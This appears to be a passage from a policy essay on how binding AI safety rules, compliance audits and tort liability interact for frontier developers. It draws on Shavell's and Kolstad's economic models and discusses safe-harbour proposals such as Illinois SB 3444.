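The FRONTIER Act would prevent the crudest conflicts of interest by barring developers from paying compliance auditors more for a favourable result and barring either from having a financial interest in the other. But auditors in Gujarat had a reason to write clean reports even without a bonus, because a plant might hire someone else after a bad one. The bill leaves that incentive in place. It is even less specific about how verifiers would be paid, though their judgments matter more, and it leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations that Commerce would write. California's rule against interests that impair objectivity could in theory cover an auditor's hope of repeat business, but a reading that strict would disqualify almost any auditor that depends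 on its clients for work.

Engineers can check a chimney more easily than a safety case. Two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe, and rewarding verifiers for agreeing with the second team could teach them to say what everyone else says. Repeat checks would work better for factual matters, such as whether a verifier ran a test and whether another team gets a similar score. They would also be affordable. Five very large developers would produce at least ten reports a year under the bill, so repeating one in five would mean two extra assessments.

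Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat if only two or three verifiers had the necessary skills, and developers would worry about a verifier that had just worked for a competitor. Central payment is simpler because the bill already charges large developers fees to pay for a government register, and the government could collect the verifiers' fees in the same way. But the bill tells each developer to retain its own verifier, so Congress would probably have to amend it before officials could choose the verifier instead.

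## How should rules and liability be combined for the same developer?

A licensed verifier can approve a model that later hurts someone. If the victim sues, the developer will argue that it followed every rule, and the victim will argue that the rules required too little. Legislators who write binding rules have to decide beforehand how much weight compliance should carry in that lawsuit. Economists studied the same problem in the 1980s, with drugs and toxic waste in mind, and their results are useful for AI if we keep track of their assumptions.

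### A floor with liability above it

The second of Shavell's 1984 papers starts from the weaknesses of regulation and liability. A regulator can't see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all of them. Companies know their own risks, but they take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay the full damages. If they must meet a standard and also pay for the harm they do, those with the most to lose in court will do more than the standard requires. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, so low-risk companies waste less money on precautions.

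Suppose three developers, A, B and C, can each spend 0, 5 or 12 on care, which leaves a 30%, 20% or 10% chance of an accident. An accident at A or B would cause harm of 100. A could pay for all of it, but B could pay only 30. An accident at C would cause harm of 20, and C could pay for all of it. The table shows the cost to society, which is the spending on care plus the expected harm.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
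|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 22 | 30 | 6 | 58 |
| Best rule alone (care of 12) | 22 | 22 | 14 | 58 |
| Liability plus a floor of 5 | 22 | 25 | 9 | 56 |
| Floor of 5 that ends liability | 25 | 25 | 9 | 59 |

Under liability alone, A spends 12 because that minimizes its total cost. B spends nothing because it expects to pay only 9 in damages if it is careless, while spending 5 would bring its total cost to 11. C also spends nothing, and rightly, because spending 5 would prevent only 2 of expected harm. A rule requiring each to spend 12 makes B careful but wastes C's money. With a floor of 5, liability still makes A spend 12, B has to spend at least 5, and C wastes less than under the rule of 12. But if meeting the floor ended liability, A would cut its spending to 5, and society would do worse than with either method alone. The totals are the same under strict liability and negligence.

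In Shavell's example from the working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), companies could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If each company has $80,000 and faces a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70, and that standard raises spending only at companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. If each has $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, it is $86.12 again, because fear of a lawsuit would no longer make any company spend more than that.

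The last case is the closest to a man-made pandemic. No developer could pay for one, so all of them resemble B, and a regulator facing three copies of B should set the floor at 12, just as it would if nobody could sue. Developers' liability is therefore no reason to relax the rules on pathogens. The regulator can relax the rules for harms that developers could pay for and victims could trace, such as a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. Under Shavell's model, no rule is needed for bad tax advice, where liability works fully. The same developer can be like A for one risk and like B for another, which is a good reason to set rules by risk rather than by company.

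Shavell also considers a danger that only the regulator can measure. In his example, companies with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued expect this danger to add $10,000 to the harm. If the regulator knows that it adds $20,000, the best floor alongside liability is $81 instead of $70. If it adds nothing, no floor is necessary, because the companies are already worried enough. An agency with secret intelligence about people trying to make a pathogen might similarly know that the danger is greater than companies expect.

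### When nobody knows what a court will require

Under negligence, a developer may also have little idea what a court will count as reasonable care. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that this uncertainty can distort how much care companies take, even if every company can pay and every victim sues. Taking more care makes an accident less likely and also makes a court less likely to find the company careless. If companies can predict the court's standard fairly well, the second benefit can lead them to take too much care. If they can hardly predict it at all, a little more care does little to protect them from liability, and they take too little. The 1987 working paper by Kolstad and colleagues gives genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and frontier AI is a similar case.

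Suppose A thinks a court is equally likely to require care costing 0, 5 or 12. If A spends 5, there is a one in three chance that the court would require more, so A expects to pay about 6.7 in damages, or 11.7 in total. Spending 12 would protect it from any claim, but 11.7 is less than 12, so A spends 5, although society would prefer 12.

Now suppose a regulator sets a floor of 5. A is already spending that much, but it now knows that no court will accept less. If it thinks the two remaining standards are equally likely, it expects staying at 5 to cost 15 in total, including 10 in damages. It therefore takes more care and spends 12, although the rule requires only the 5 it was already spending.

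Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on what developers infer from the rule. They assume that a company rules out only the standards below the floor. If A instead inferred that a court would accept whatever the regulator accepts, it would stay at 5. A law that fully protected anyone who met the rule would make that inference correct. The uncertainty also must not already make companies overcautious, because a floor would then make matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, found that the argument needs one more assumption, though a mild one.

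### Competition, mistakes and irreversible harm

Neither model includes competition between developers. In the three-developer example, A gains only 3 by spending 12 on care instead of the floor of 5. If the extra care delayed its product and reduced its profits by more than 3, A would spend only 5. The total cost to society would then rise from 56 to 59, even if the profits A avoided losing would have gone to a competitor. Requiring every developer to spend 12 would be better, at 58, because none could get ahead by spending less. Competition is therefore a reason to set the floor higher than Shavell's model suggests.

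The models also assume that the regulator sets and enforces the rule without mistakes, except that in Shavell's it can't tell companies apart. The example suggests that liability reduces the cost of some mistakes. With liability, society's cost is between 56 and 58 whichever of the three floors the regulator chooses. Without it, the cost is 58 with a floor of 12, 59 with a floor of 5 and 66 with no floor. This is a strong argument for keeping liability alongside rules that a captured agency might weaken. Liability doesn't help much when the regulator requires useless precautions. A compulsory test that cost each developer 5 and prevented nothing would add 15 to the total, whatever the courts did.

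For AI, the models' most serious omission is irreversible harm. They treat harm as a sum of money and cannot represent the value of delaying a release to learn more. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* addresses part of this problem. It concludes that negligence alone is inefficient when victims of death or serious injury are only partly compensated, and that the best policy may combine it with regulation. But a regulator using Shavell's method would still weigh B's danger against C's wasted money, and that balance changes completely if B could cause a catastrophe. If B's accident did 10,000 of harm, raising the floor from 5 to 12 would prevent 1,000 of expected harm at B for 14 in extra spending by B and C.

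### Should obeying the rules protect a developer?

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. The term can also mean protection from regulators, and Faegre Drinker (2025) uses it this way when describing what Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would offer AI developers. Protection from victims' lawsuits is harder to justify. Shavell wrote that, as a general principle of American law, meeting regulatory requirements didn't make a company immune from liability, and Kolstad and colleagues wrote in 1987 that no court accepted compliance as a complete defence to negligence.

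Supporters have a reasonable case for changing this, partly because it would make liability more predictable. The law firm Pillsbury argued that certification under an early version of California's SB 813 would reduce uncertainty and encourage responsible innovation by giving developers a strong defence in some lawsuits. If uncertainty is making companies overcautious, a clear standard could also persuade a hospital supplier to release a useful medical chatbot it would otherwise withhold.

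A safe harbour may also encourage companies to take part in a useful activity or a voluntary safety scheme. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) find that when judges and regulators both make mistakes, combining rules with litigation can encourage activity. Ball's private governance scheme uses protection from lawsuits to attract developers. But a government doesn't have to offer developers an incentive to join a compulsory scheme, so this second reason for a safe harbour is weak where the rules are binding.

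Insurers would benefit too, because they could price a policy more easily if they knew when their client would owe damages. But a company that can't owe damages has no reason to buy liability cover, and its insurer would stop inspecting it. A safe harbour therefore helps insurance only if the developer still faces a substantial risk of owing damages.

The main objection, shown in the table, is that A reduces its care to the minimum the rule requires. The loss is greater when the rule is out of date. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2610* gives a business at least a year to adopt an updated cybersecurity standard, and the business's programme still meets the law's requirements in the meantime. This is fair to a small business. But OpenAI's models went from High to Critical hacking ability in seven months, so a frontier developer with the same grace period could have kept its legal protection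 while using safeguards designed for a much weaker model.

California has considered several degrees of protection from liability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill originally gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model that an approved private body had certified. A summary of an earlier version in LegiPlex's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* mentions a presumption of reasonable care instead. The laws that Governor Newsom signed appear to offer less protection, since Mondaq reports only that an audit can help reduce liability.

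The audit's scope matters as much as the degree of protection. The California Assembly's analysis of a later version of SB 813 distinguishes an audit of compliance with state law from an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". Passing the compliance audit should count for little in a case about catastrophic risk, because California's frontier law mostly requires a developer to follow its own plan. If the advanced standard was demanding, meeting it could be good evidence of care.

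A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is a sensible compromise. The court presumes that a developer was careful if it met the rule, but the victim can win by showing that it should have done more. Suppose A would owe nothing if it spent 12. If it stops at 5, its expected damages are 20 times the chance that a victim could overcome the presumption, so spending the other 7 is worthwhile if that chance is above 35%. Below 35%, A would stop at 5, as it would with complete immunity.

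Victims therefore need a realistic chance of overcoming the presumption. A legislature could give them access to the developer's test results, and could withdraw the presumption if the developer hid something from the regulator or knew about a danger that the rule didn't cover. It could also exempt compliant developers from punitive damages only. A would still spend 12, because it would have to compensate victims in full. But this exemption would rule out Weil's near-miss damages for compliant developers, even when an accident showed that the rules had missed a much larger danger.

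### The Illinois bill

A bill in Illinois would have given developers much broader protection. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. It would have protected a developer from liability for any "critical harm" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer had published a safety plan, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the model at release.

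Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. These are some of the main harms that the binding rules are supposed to prevent.

The bill required very little in return. The plan had to summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer didn't need a new plan or report for a new model if it reasonably expected no material difference from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by having a similar plan and agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, though the agency could not have stopped a release.

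In the three-developer example, this is close to a floor of zero that ends liability. All three developers would spend nothing, and the cost to society would be 66, the worst result of any arrangement considered. The real bill would have done somewhat better, because it left developers liable for recklessness and some would have written serious plans. But it would have reversed the usual relationship between harm and liability, since a careless developer could have owed damages if its model helped someone injure 99 people with a chemical weapon but nothing if it helped them injure 100.

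The bill would have removed a large developer's incentive to prevent harm it could pay for, without putting an adequate rule in its place. The protection would have started at $1 billion, and a developer worth $500 billion could pay for a great deal of harm above that. Even the nuclear industry, which has strict licensing and limited liability, has to pay up to its limit. The best argument for such a bill is that liability does little to prevent a catastrophe that no company could pay for, so society loses little by giving it up. That may be roughly true of a $10 trillion pandemic, but the bill would also have covered much smaller harms.

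Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities doesn't typically depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI's spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology.

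In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability protection, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. The company said it had backed the bill for other reasons and had not commented on that provision. This explanation is hard to accept, since the bill's sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI" and the protection was its main provision. Later that month, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the audit law, which both companies had endorsed.

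In March 2026 the Trump administration recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. This protection would be broader than the Illinois bill's in one respect, because it would cover a developer whose model helped a terrorist make a pathogen, apparently even if the developer had not published a safety plan. But it would leave developers responsible for what their agents do unprompted, which the Illinois bill often would not.

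### Evidence for courts, insurers and regulators

Rules can make lawsuits easier to win. Courts in many American states treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, while courts in other states treat it as evidence of negligence. A victim can't sue under Illinois's SB 315, but she could try to use a breach of it as evidence in an ordinary negligence claim. She would have to show that the breach caused her injury, which a missing safeguard might have done but a report published a month late almost certainly didn't. This is another reason for rules to require safeguards as well as documents.

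Audits can provide the evidence that claimants usually lack. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an audit report under SB 315 must cover the state of the developer's internal controls and any material departures from its framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward. In California, registered auditors will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. If someone is injured, a court could order the developer or the auditor to produce these records, which might show that the developer skipped a test that would have revealed the danger.

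The same possibility gives developers a reason to report less. In Illinois, a first violation of SB 315 costs at most $1 million. If an honest incident report would add $50 million to the damages a developer expects to pay, the fine is too small to make it report. A legislature could stop claimants from using the report itself in court while letting them prove the same facts in other ways. It could also give the presumption of reasonable care only to developers that reported their incidents fully and on time. The second option seems better, because a developer that concealed an incident would lose the presumption in every later lawsuit about that model.

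Insurers can connect rules and liability even without a lawsuit. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that failed its audit, and could require one that passed to take precautions beyond the legal minimum.

Regulators can also learn from lawsuits where a rule is missing. If the court hearing California's case against OpenAI finds that a particular way of isolating test environments would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, a regulator could require it of every developer before they have accidents of their own. If victims of AI-assisted fraud keep losing because they can't prove which model the criminal used, lawmakers will know that liability isn't controlling that risk and that they may need to require record-keeping. Since most claims settle, a regulator could also require developers to report settlements over serious injuries, including what went wrong and what they changed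 afterwards.
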